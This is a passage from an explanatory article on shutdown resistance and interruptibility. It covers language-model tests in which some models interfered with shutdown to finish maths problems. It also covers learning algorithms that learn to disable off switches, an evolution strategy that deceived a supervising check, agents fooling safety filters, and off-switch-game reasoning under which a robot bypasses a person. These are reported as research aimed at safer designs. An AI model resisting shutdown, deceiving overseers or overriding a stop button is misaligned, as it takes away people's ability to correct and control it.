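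Most of the evidence about why models do this comes from a related software-only test. A model works through a short series of maths problems and partway through receives a warning that asking for the next problem will shut down the computer. It can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or it can interfere. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models.

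According to ScienceAlert, eight of the thirteen models interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instructions about it, and six still did when told to allow it. xAI's Grok 4 interfered in about 93% of trials without the instruction and 72% with it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed shutdown unless told to avoid it. These models date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

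Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive, which is that the models were told both to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar test and counted anything except going straight ahead with the shutdown as a failure to comply. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown. The figure rose to 84% when the instructions said that a shutdown might come and that it must comply. In the remaining runs, the model's written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress.

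The team then stated that shutdown took priority over all other instructions, and compliance rose to 100% and stayed there even when the model learned that it would be wiped and replaced. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every run with the new wording. In a separate test, the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. A model trying to stay on for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist then.

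A small replication supports part of this. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with the original wording and in none of 100 with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. It also reports that in a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, Gemini's reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Its behaviour may therefore not show how it would respond to a shutdown it treated as real.

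In their 2026 journal paper, Schlatter and colleagues also found that wording matters, but ambiguity doesn't fully explain their results. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. ScienceAlert attributes that figure to Grok 4, with the instruction in the system prompt, the part of the input that should carry more authority. One version of the instruction told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which leaves little room for misunderstanding. However, Google DeepMind didn't report any tests of Grok 4, so its stronger wording might have worked there too. On the robot dog, Palisade Research found that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the interference but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

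Both groups connect the behaviour to the unfinished task, but they differ more on how worrying that is. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people have long worried about. On this view, the clearer instructions merely outweighed the model's reason to resist, and developers can't write such an instruction for every situation. A co-author replied that the results show only a reason to resist tied to one task, not a general tendency to stay on. The experiments can't settle this, because a model with either could comply when the instructions are clear enough.

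### Unfinished tasks and learned penalties

An unfinished task and a damage penalty can both lead to resistance, but only the damage penalty should still give a system reason to resist once the work is done. A model that resists so it can finish its maths has no reason to resist after handing in the answers. A legged robot that would collapse when its power is cut loses as many points for damage after its last box as before it. A downtime penalty is closer to the unfinished task, since a stop adds no penalty if the robot would have been idle anyway. Amin and colleagues' reward of −1 a step until success is similar because it also ends with the task.

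Watching a robot avoid damage isn't enough to tell why it does so. Petr Lebedev, a spokesperson for the team behind the maths test, gave ScienceAlert the example of a robot that looks both ways when it crosses the road to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need a damage penalty to do this, because it can't deliver the coffee if a car hits it.

Lebedev suggests that the tendency to finish a task comes from training, because reinforcement learning rewards language models for getting round obstacles to a solution and they treat a shutdown as another obstacle. When asked, some of the models gave finishing the maths as their reason, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour doesn't prove the cause. If Lebedev is right, the reward that made the robot dog's controller resist had nothing to do with protecting the dog.

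The remedy depends on what causes the interference. In these tests, changing the wording was enough to stop o4-mini from interfering. A walking policy that takes only joint angles and other sensor readings as input can't follow a written instruction, so its designer would have to change the reward or the way it learns from interruptions, and then retrain it.

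## Can a robot learn from experience without learning to avoid interruptions?

Under some conditions, a robot can learn from experience without learning to avoid interruptions. Some learning algorithms arrive at the same policy whether or not people interrupt the robot during training, and engineers can get a similar result from other algorithms by changing how they record a stop. However, the proofs cover only simplified worlds, and a careless choice of penalty or log format can restore the incentive to avoid being stopped.

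### Interruptions as a temporary change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard account. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in, which earns a bigger reward. It rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out, so the robot has more reason to stay in and sort. They change what the robot learns even though the designer's reward is correct.

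Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, so that it doesn't appear to be part of the task. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I, the chance that something calls for an interruption in a given situation;
- θ, the chance that the call takes effect;
- π^INT, the policy that the robot follows while interrupted, such as stopping all motion.

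At each step, the robot follows the interruption policy π^INT with probability θ × I and its own base policy otherwise. In the training data, an interruption looks as if the robot had decided to stop.

The value of θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1. If every attempt to go through a doorway ended in an interruption, the robot would never collect data about the other side, and the algorithm might not find the best policy.

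A base policy is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π^INT, some schedule of θ rising to 1 lets it become as good in the long run as the best uninterrupted policy. The comparison starts from the situations the interrupted robot has reached and assumes no further interruptions, so the robot should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It still stops when interrupted, because π^INT then replaces the base policy.

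### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two classic algorithms show what this requires. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in situation s. After every step, the algorithm has a reward r and a new situation s′, and it moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

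Q-learning uses the highest value among the actions a′ available in s′, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Sarsa is therefore *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour the robot is following. Q-learning is *off-policy*, because it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the robot follows a different one.

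A two-state example, adapted from Orseau and Armstrong, shows the difference. A robot in a storeroom can sort boxes for 0.9 points and stay there, or carry a box into the aisle for 1 point. From the aisle, it can carry another box back for 1 point or return empty for no points. When it is in the aisle, a supervisor interrupts it half the time and makes it return empty. The discount factor is 0.5.

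Without interruptions, carrying boxes both ways is best and worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 from either place. Q-learning reaches the same values with interruptions. A forced empty return lowers the estimate for returning empty, but the update for entering the aisle uses only the value of the best action there, which is still 2. Carrying a box out of the storeroom is still worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and sorting is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9.

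Sarsa averages over what happens in the aisle. Once its values settle, carrying a box back is worth 1.9 and returning empty is worth 0.9. Each happens half the time, so being in the aisle is worth 1.4, and carrying a box out of the storeroom is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7. Sorting forever is worth more, 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the robot stays in the storeroom, where nobody interrupts it.

| Algorithm | Value of carrying a box out | Value of sorting | What the robot learns to do |
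|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 1.9 | Carry boxes |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | Stay in the storeroom |
| Safe-Sarsa | 2.0 | 1.9 | Carry boxes |

Safe-Sarsa, the repaired version of Sarsa, changes one term in the update. When an interruption forces the robot's next action, the update instead draws a′ from the base policy, which is the policy the robot would have followed if left alone. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They also prove a weaker version of this property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. That result is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being shut down.

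### Limits of the proofs

These results describe the limit of endless training, so we can't infer from them how a robot behaves after a million steps. They also require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which is hard to allow when the robot can break itself.

The schedule for θ is awkward too. Orseau and Armstrong offer one schedule, θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, one press in twenty would still have no effect after about 485 million steps. A smaller c makes this less frequent, but no one would accept an emergency stop that ignores some presses on purpose. If people press the button only some of the time in any given situation, the robot can keep exploring even when every press works. A protective stop that triggers every time someone comes within a metre prevents the robot from exploring in that situation.

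Many robots also learn by other methods, including policy-gradient methods such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization). These methods are on-policy, meaning they adjust the policy directly using the results of its own recent behaviour. Leike and colleagues class them, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the interruption in their gridworld. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods are easy to fix.

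The largest gap between the proofs and a real robot is that the proofs treat an interruption as an override of the robot's actions, while a real stop also changes the world. It can leave the robot without power, on the floor or in another room. If the training data records these changes as things that happened to the robot, even Q-learning will count them as part of the task. Riedl and Harrison trained their agent with Q-learning, and it still learned to disable its button. In their simulation, someone steered the agent away from its work after the button was pressed, and the agent lost points until it got back. It probably learned to disable the button because its data contained the displacement but no action of its own to account for it.

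If the data records the stop as an action, the robot need not learn to avoid stops, even ones that damage it. Suppose a legged robot falls when its power is cut, and the log records this as the action "apply no torque", with a penalty of 100. Q-learning would give a very low value to applying no torque while standing. It would not lower the value of the steps that led up to the stop, because it calculates their value as if the robot will take the best available action afterward.

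Safe interruptibility also does not give the robot a reason to protect the emergency stop. A robot that is indifferent to interruptions may still leave a pallet in front of the button if that is the quickest place to put it.

### Recording a stop as truncation

Engineers can get much of the same effect through how they log the end of an episode. *Gymnasium*, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes between *termination* and *truncation*. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain the difference with a racing game in their paper *Gymnasium* (2024). If the race ends in termination after the last lap, nothing beyond the finish line counts, so the car loses nothing by crashing just after it. If the race ends in truncation, the episode has only run out of time, and the car learns to drive as though the race would continue.

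The difference lies in what the algorithm adds for the future. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the target for each update as:

- r, if the environment ended the episode (termination);
- r + γV(s′), in every other case, including when time runs out.

V(s′) is the algorithm's estimate of the reward the robot would have received by continuing. Pardo and colleagues use the second line whenever something outside the environment ends an episode, and an engineer can choose to count a person pressing a stop button as an outside cause.

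This changes the earlier example, in which the warehouse robot earns 1 point a minute and faces a 1% chance each minute of a permanent stop. Logged as termination, the stop is worth 0 and V is about 50.3, as before. Logged as truncation, it is worth the same as carrying on:

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.99 × V + 0.01 × V) = 1 + 0.99V = 100

A robot that nobody can stop also has a value of 100, so the learned values don't reward preventing a stop. Spending 34 minutes making itself impossible to switch off used to raise the robot's value slightly, from 50.3 to 50.5, but now lowers it from 100 to about 71. The real robot still loses all its future work when someone stops it, but training no longer counts that loss.

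Ending an episode can strongly discourage the behavior that caused it, even without any other penalty. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained a simulated car whose episode ended as soon as it broke a safety rule, such as by crossing a wall. The car received no other penalty, but it broke the rules less often as training went on, because each violation meant losing the rewards it would have earned later. If emergency stops were logged as terminations, a robot would learn to avoid them in the same way.

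Truncation also works with PPO, because PPO uses value estimates. Pardo and colleagues used it to train a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and the hopper learned to keep hopping for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that treating time limits as truncations significantly improved simulated walking, and observed that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. A paper's list of rewards may therefore not show whether its robot had a reason to avoid stops.

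Truncation only removes the value of the lost work. If a stop damages the robot and the 20-point penalty from the earlier example enters the log before the episode ends, the calculation becomes:

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.99 × V + 0.01 × (V − 20)) = 80.2

Preventing stops is then worth 19.8 points. A ten-minute stop causes a similar problem if the software keeps recording while the robot stands idle, because the lost boxes and the downtime penalty go into the data. The engineer has to end the record when the stop begins and start a new one when work resumes.

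The method also depends on a good estimate of V(s′). If people always stop the robot at the same spot, the algorithm has no data on what would have happened next, so V(s′) is a guess. Methods that score a policy only by its total reward in each episode don't estimate V(s′), so they can't add it.

Truncation also discards information. A supervisor who stops the arm just before it hits a rack knows that the arm was doing something wrong, but the robot learns from the truncated record as if work had continued normally. Deleting interrupted episodes altogether could be worse, since the remaining data would include only the times when nobody saw a reason to step in. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias.

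### Continuing in simulation

Riedl and Harrison propose simulating the learner's future instead of estimating it. When someone presses the button, the physical robot halts and a person can steer it. Meanwhile, the learning software receives sensor readings from a virtual copy of the workplace, sends commands to a virtual robot, and continues to collect reward.

Switching back takes two phases because the real robot may now be far from its work. First, a frozen copy of the policy drives the real robot while the original keeps learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a situation that gives the highest reward it has ever received, the software deletes the frozen copy and reconnects the original.

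Riedl and Harrison tested this in a gridworld where the agent earns 10 points for each step at its workplace and loses 1 for each step elsewhere, over trials of 1,000 steps. An agent that was never interrupted scored 9,967. An agent interrupted only after training never disabled the button and scored 5,655. An agent interrupted during training learned to disable the button and scored 9,945, losing only 22 points to the detour. An agent with the virtual world left the button alone and had a recorded score of 9,967, although its body spent 263 steps away from work or on the way back.

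When the researchers skipped the second phase of the switch and reconnected the agent as soon as the button was released, its score fell to 9,758, so it could gain by disabling the button. In a variant with the button moved and no penalty for being elsewhere, this agent disabled the button every time, but the full procedure prevented this behavior.

The paper does not prove that the method always works. The method assumes that the agent cannot inspect or alter the rerouting, and that the simulation closely matches reality. If work is easier in the simulation, the agent could learn to get itself interrupted. A warehouse operator would need to run a convincing virtual warehouse for every robot that is still learning, whereas truncation needs only a value estimate that the training software usually already has.

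### When ignoring interruptions means ignoring damage

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) puts these cases into one framework, the modified-action Markov decision process. It extends the usual model with a rule that determines which action the robot carries out, given its situation and policy. The rule can represent a person's override, a safety constraint or a damaged motor that no longer does what the policy commands. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the agent in this model sees its situation when it chooses an action, but not whether an override will follow.

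Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner might respond to being overridden. It may steer towards situations where overrides are less restrictive, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it may change its policy to avoid triggering an override in its current situation, for instance by looking harmless to whoever inspects it.

They tested four algorithms: Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa (which they call Empirical Sarsa), Virtual Sarsa (which is close to Safe-Sarsa), and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and keeps changes that raise the total reward. One test was the off-switch gridworld. In another, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. The whisky represents damage the agent does to itself.

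In a third test, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. It could earn an extra point in either place by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before any real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Under the supervisor |
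|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits the flaw and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Stays in simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves well in simulation, then exploits the flaw for real |

Whether a learning algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether its update uses the action that the policy would have chosen or the one that the override imposed. Leike and colleagues had suggested that it depends on whether the algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides, although its off-switch result was unstable late in training.

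The evolution strategy earned the most reward in the supervisor test by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable in this test because their failures reveal the flaw in the reward.

The whisky results are the bigger problem for a self-protective robot. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid damaging themselves, both because they learn as though every future action will happen as chosen. A warehouse robot trained this way might wear out a wheel motor because its training doesn't account for the damage to its steering.

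A robot can learn from damage without learning to avoid interruptions if its designers log the two differently. The log should record the action the robot carried out when a person stops it, but the action the policy chose when the robot is damaged, so that the robot learns what that choice leads to. This works when the override depends only on the situation and the chosen action. It fails when a supervisor inspects the whole policy, as in the third test.

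### Several robots learning together

A fleet can learn to avoid interruptions even if each robot uses an algorithm that is safe by itself. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does this when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore get more reward by tailgating, despite a small penalty for it. The tailgating keeps Adam from braking even though his controls still work.

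Nobody interrupts Bob's car, but it learns from what happens to Adam's, so a rule for handling its own interruptions doesn't help. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem is solvable if each learner can see what all the others did and uses an update, such as Q-learning's, that doesn't depend on the interruptions. Learners that track only their own actions need a signal whenever another learner is interrupted, so that they can remove the affected observations from their data. In a warehouse, a stop on one robot would have to be recorded in the logs of the robots working around it.

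### Safety filters and penalties for corrections

Many recent robots train with a *safety filter*, a program that checks proposed actions and replaces unsafe ones. A filter interrupts far more often than a person does, and designers usually want the policy to learn from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a policy trained without its filter may never learn to act safely, while one trained with the filter may come to rely on it.

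Oh and colleagues treat the safety filter as part of the environment and leave its corrections out of the reward. They prove that if the filter prevents every violation and changes an action only when it has to, the best policy learned this way performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter through training.

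A robot that adapts to a filter still learns that some corrections reduce its reward. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. That is harmless if the robot can avoid overrides only by acting safely. But real filters have flaws. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

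Adding a penalty for corrections strengthens the incentive to avoid interruptions, but designers have a good reason to add one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem they are trying to solve action aliasing. Suppose the filter limits the warehouse robot to 0.5 metres a second near people. If the policy proposes 1 or 2 metres a second, the robot moves at 0.5 either way and gets the same reward, so the policy has little chance to learn that 1 was closer to the limit. A common remedy is to subtract an amount from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction. The paper cites earlier work, including tests on real quadrotors, in which agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with fixed penalties or none.

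The robot can avoid this penalty by proposing a speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, as the designer intended, or by working where the filter's sensors don't detect people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead adds a separate training term that pulls each proposed action towards the filtered one. Because that term compares two actions in the same situation, it should give the policy less incentive to seek out places where the filter rarely acts.

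A person's stop is harder to anticipate than a speed limit. The robot usually can't predict the press and stop in advance, so it can reduce a penalty for stops only by making presses less likely, whether by giving people less cause to press the button or in some other way. In the warehouse example, logging stops as truncation removed the incentive to prevent them. Deducting 3 points for each stop, as if it were another correction, would make preventing one worth about 3 points again. To penalise the filter's corrections but not people's stops, a designer needs a log that records whether the filter or a person overrode the robot.

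## Would a robot that is unsure of its goal leave its off switch alone?

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to leave its off switch alone if the person at the switch usually knows better. That reason weakens as the person makes more mistakes, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain of its goal. Safe interruptibility only keeps a robot from learning to avoid stops. Making the robot unsure of its goal goes further, because it is meant to leave the robot better off, by its own measure, with a working switch.

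### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that has one action in mind. For the warehouse robot, this could be taking a loaded pallet through a narrow aisle to save time. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, for instance by disabling the off switch and going ahead;
- switch itself off;
- announce the action and wait, so that a person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

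U is the value of the action to the person, and being switched off has a value of 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U. It has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value. The person knows whether the shortcut is a good idea but can't write down a complete formula for what makes it one.

If the robot acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average of U under its belief. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. Without the person's help, then, the best it can expect is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is U or 0, whichever is larger. The gain from waiting is the difference:

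gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's expected gain from letting the person decide can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, where U is the action's value to the person. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. In this case, the information is the person's choice.

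Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. It expects the shortcut to be worthwhile but sees a 31% chance that it is harmful. With Φ and φ for the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution:

E[max(U, 0)] = 1 × Φ(0.5) + 2 × φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 + 0.70 ≈ 1.40

Acting at once is worth 1, so waiting gains about 0.40. All of that comes from harmful shortcuts that the person would stop.

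The robot must also treat the press as evidence about U. If it treated presses as random, a stop would be as likely to block a good shortcut as a bad one. Waiting would then be worth only a fraction of E[U], and the robot would do better to act.

### People who press at the wrong time

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, however much is at stake. They then block good actions and allow bad ones, and the gain becomes:

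gain = (1 − ε) × 1.40 − ε × 0.40 − 1

With errors 10% of the time, the gain falls to about 0.22. Once errors pass about 22%, it is negative, and the robot expects to serve the person better by disabling the switch. How many errors it tolerates depends on how unsure it is. The same calculation for other standard deviations, with the mean still at 1, gives:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain if the person never errs | Gain with 10% errors | Error rate at which the gain reaches 0 |
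|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain) | 0 | −0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 35% |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, even if the person never makes mistakes, and it loses if the person ever does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where not waiting seems right. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool knows well enough what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

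Real people's error rates probably vary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which errors are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. The chance that the person allows the action is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), and a person with a larger β is less reliable. With β = 1 and the belief from the example, the person is wrong about 20% of the time, but the gain is still about 0.21. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across large and small decisions, the gain would be only 0.03.

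The kind of mistake the person makes also matters. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the normal distribution and the formula for human error. They show that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. In the shortcut example, the gain falls from 0.40 to about 0.26 if the person wrongly stops 10% of good actions and makes no other mistakes, but only to about 0.36 if the person instead wrongly allows 10% of bad ones.

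The gain never becomes negative if the person's only fault is failing to stop bad actions, since the robot would have taken those actions anyway, but it becomes negative at about 28% if their only fault is stopping good ones. This is awkward for emergency stops, which people should be able to press without weighing the consequences first. A robot that follows the off-switch game would count unnecessary stops as evidence of the person's poor judgement, and might conclude that it should override the button.

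A designer could strengthen the robot's reason to wait by making it more uncertain about its goal. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what it has good grounds to believe. If the designer adds more uncertainty than that, the robot chooses worse actions, and the loss in usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from.

### Why a fixed penalty teaches the robot nothing

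The damage and downtime penalties in the earlier examples are fixed numbers. If a robot treats those numbers as certain, it can't learn that they are wrong from being stopped. It may learn a fact, such as that there was a rack behind it, but not that its owner cares more about damage than the reward reflects.

In the first example, a double lift is worth 0.8 points more than a single lift if the penalty for damage is 10 points, and 1 point less if the penalty is 100. A robot with a fixed penalty of 10 will lift two boxes. If a supervisor stops it, it loses working time, and after the restart it still calculates that lifting two boxes is better.

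Suppose instead that the robot sees a 60% chance that the penalty for damage is 10 points and a 40% chance that it is 100. A double lift is then worth, on average, 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 points more than a single lift, so the robot would lift two boxes if left alone. If it lets a supervisor who knows the true penalty send it back to single lifts, its average advantage over always lifting one box rises to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 points, a gain of 0.40. The robot also learns from a stop that the penalty is 100, so it lifts one box at a time from then on.

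The same reasoning applies to a downtime penalty. A robot that is sure its owner loses half a point for every idle minute will count every stop as a loss, while one that is unsure can take a stop as a sign that the owner prefers it idle for now. But an ordinary learned policy has no belief about its reward to revise, so a designer who wanted a robot to learn from stops in this way would have to build one that estimates what people want and tracks how uncertain that estimate is.

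*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds that learning step. The person first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot uses them to estimate the person's preferences, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. In 1,000 simulations with 30 somewhat unreliable choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty, such as a neural network that outputs only a best guess.

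They also show that if communicating lowers the payoff even slightly, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. An uncertain robot defers only if the gain from deferring exceeds that loss. In the warehouse, a robot that waits a minute for approval loses 1.5 points through lost work and the downtime penalty, well above the 0.40 it gains by waiting in the shortcut example. An emergency stop avoids most of this loss because the robot can keep working until someone presses the button.

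### A robot that sees more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. A warehouse robot may have cameras on all sides and a force sensor in every joint, while its supervisor sees it from across the room. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that a robot with information the person lacks may do better by bypassing them, even if the person is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome.

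In their example, an AI assistant deletes files for someone. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the person knows that a request means modern code and still allows it only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best the two can do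 together, and it requires the assistant to bypass the person half the time.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but acts alone on one type of code when the person sees the whole number. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less. It can always defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed, but a robot can't do that in the second before a collision.

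In the file example, the person also benefits when the assistant acts alone, so this is not a failure by the game's standards. But acting alone can be dangerous when the assistant's beliefs are wrong. A robot with a faulty force sensor could use the same reasoning and decide to ignore a supervisor who can see its arm bending.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two further assumptions, that an AI system will value learning and that, if it does, it is certain to learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

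Thorstad is more optimistic about such agents, arguing that an emphatic request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could end very badly. Many agents that care about the outcome should therefore want to comply. That argument is strongest for a robot that already understands what people value and trusts their warnings, but an emergency stop also has to work on robots that don't.

### Paying the robot for its lost future

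In another design, called *utility indifference*, the robot is certain of its goal, but the designer adds a correction to that goal so that shutting down always has the same expected value as continuing. The robot then has no reason to prefer one over the other. Soares and colleagues examined this design, which builds on a proposal by Armstrong, in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*.

For the warehouse robot with an unlimited future, the correction for a permanent stop is 100 points. In an eight-hour shift, the correction has to shrink as the remaining work runs out, unlike the flat reward of 50 points in the earlier example. Logging a stop as truncation has the same effect on the values a robot learns, but this correction is part of the goal the robot pursues while it works.

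The correction has to be accurate. If it is 5 points too low and the chance of a stop is 1% each minute, removing that risk is worth about 2.5 points to the robot by the earlier formula. If it is 5 points too high, the robot has a similar reason to cause a stop.

Even a perfect correction gives the robot no reason to protect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise *Corrigibility* as showing that, at best, the robot becomes indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Soares and colleagues wanted more than indifference. In Thorstad's summary, their conditions for a *corrigible* agent include that it tolerates attempts to turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair broken safety measures. An indifferent warehouse robot that noticed a broken wire in its stop button would not report it if doing so meant moving one fewer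 box.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Indifference is also fragile, since one extra box on either side turns it into a preference. Thornley aims for a lack of preference that survives such small advantages. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which they abbreviate to POST. A *trajectory* is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is the time that takes.

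A warehouse robot that satisfies POST prefers an eight-hour shift with 480 boxes to an eight-hour shift with 450. It has no preference between a four-hour shift with 240 boxes and an eight-hour shift with 480. It still has no preference if the longer shift offers 481 boxes, or 1,000, whereas a robot that was indifferent between the original two shifts would now prefer the longer one. Here, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

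Leaving an off switch alone depends on a further condition, *Neutrality*, which roughly means that the agent never gives anything up to change how likely it is to stop at one time rather than another. Suppose that blocking the button takes a minute, so the robot gets one box fewer done, whether the shift turns out to be long or short. Blocking it makes a long shift more likely but leaves the robot worse off in a shift of any given length, so a neutral robot leaves the button alone. Thornley has proved that POST implies Neutrality if the agent meets certain other conditions. The proposal is meant as a failsafe that should hold even if training gives the agent the wrong goals in other respects.

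Thornley and colleagues train such agents with a reward called DReST. The agent plays the same situation many times in a row and can't tell the rounds apart. The reward for each round is the agent's score divided by the best possible score for the trajectory length it chose, multiplied by a factor that shrinks the more often the agent has already chosen that length. For example, the factor might fall by 10% with each repeat. If the agent has then chosen the long trajectory three times and the short one once, a perfect long round earns 81% as much as a perfect short one. Because the agent can't keep count, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then score as high as it can within that length.

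The first experiments used simple agents in small gridworlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) moved on to neural networks and language models. The team updated the paper in October 2026, after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the earlier language-model results. The figures below come from the update.

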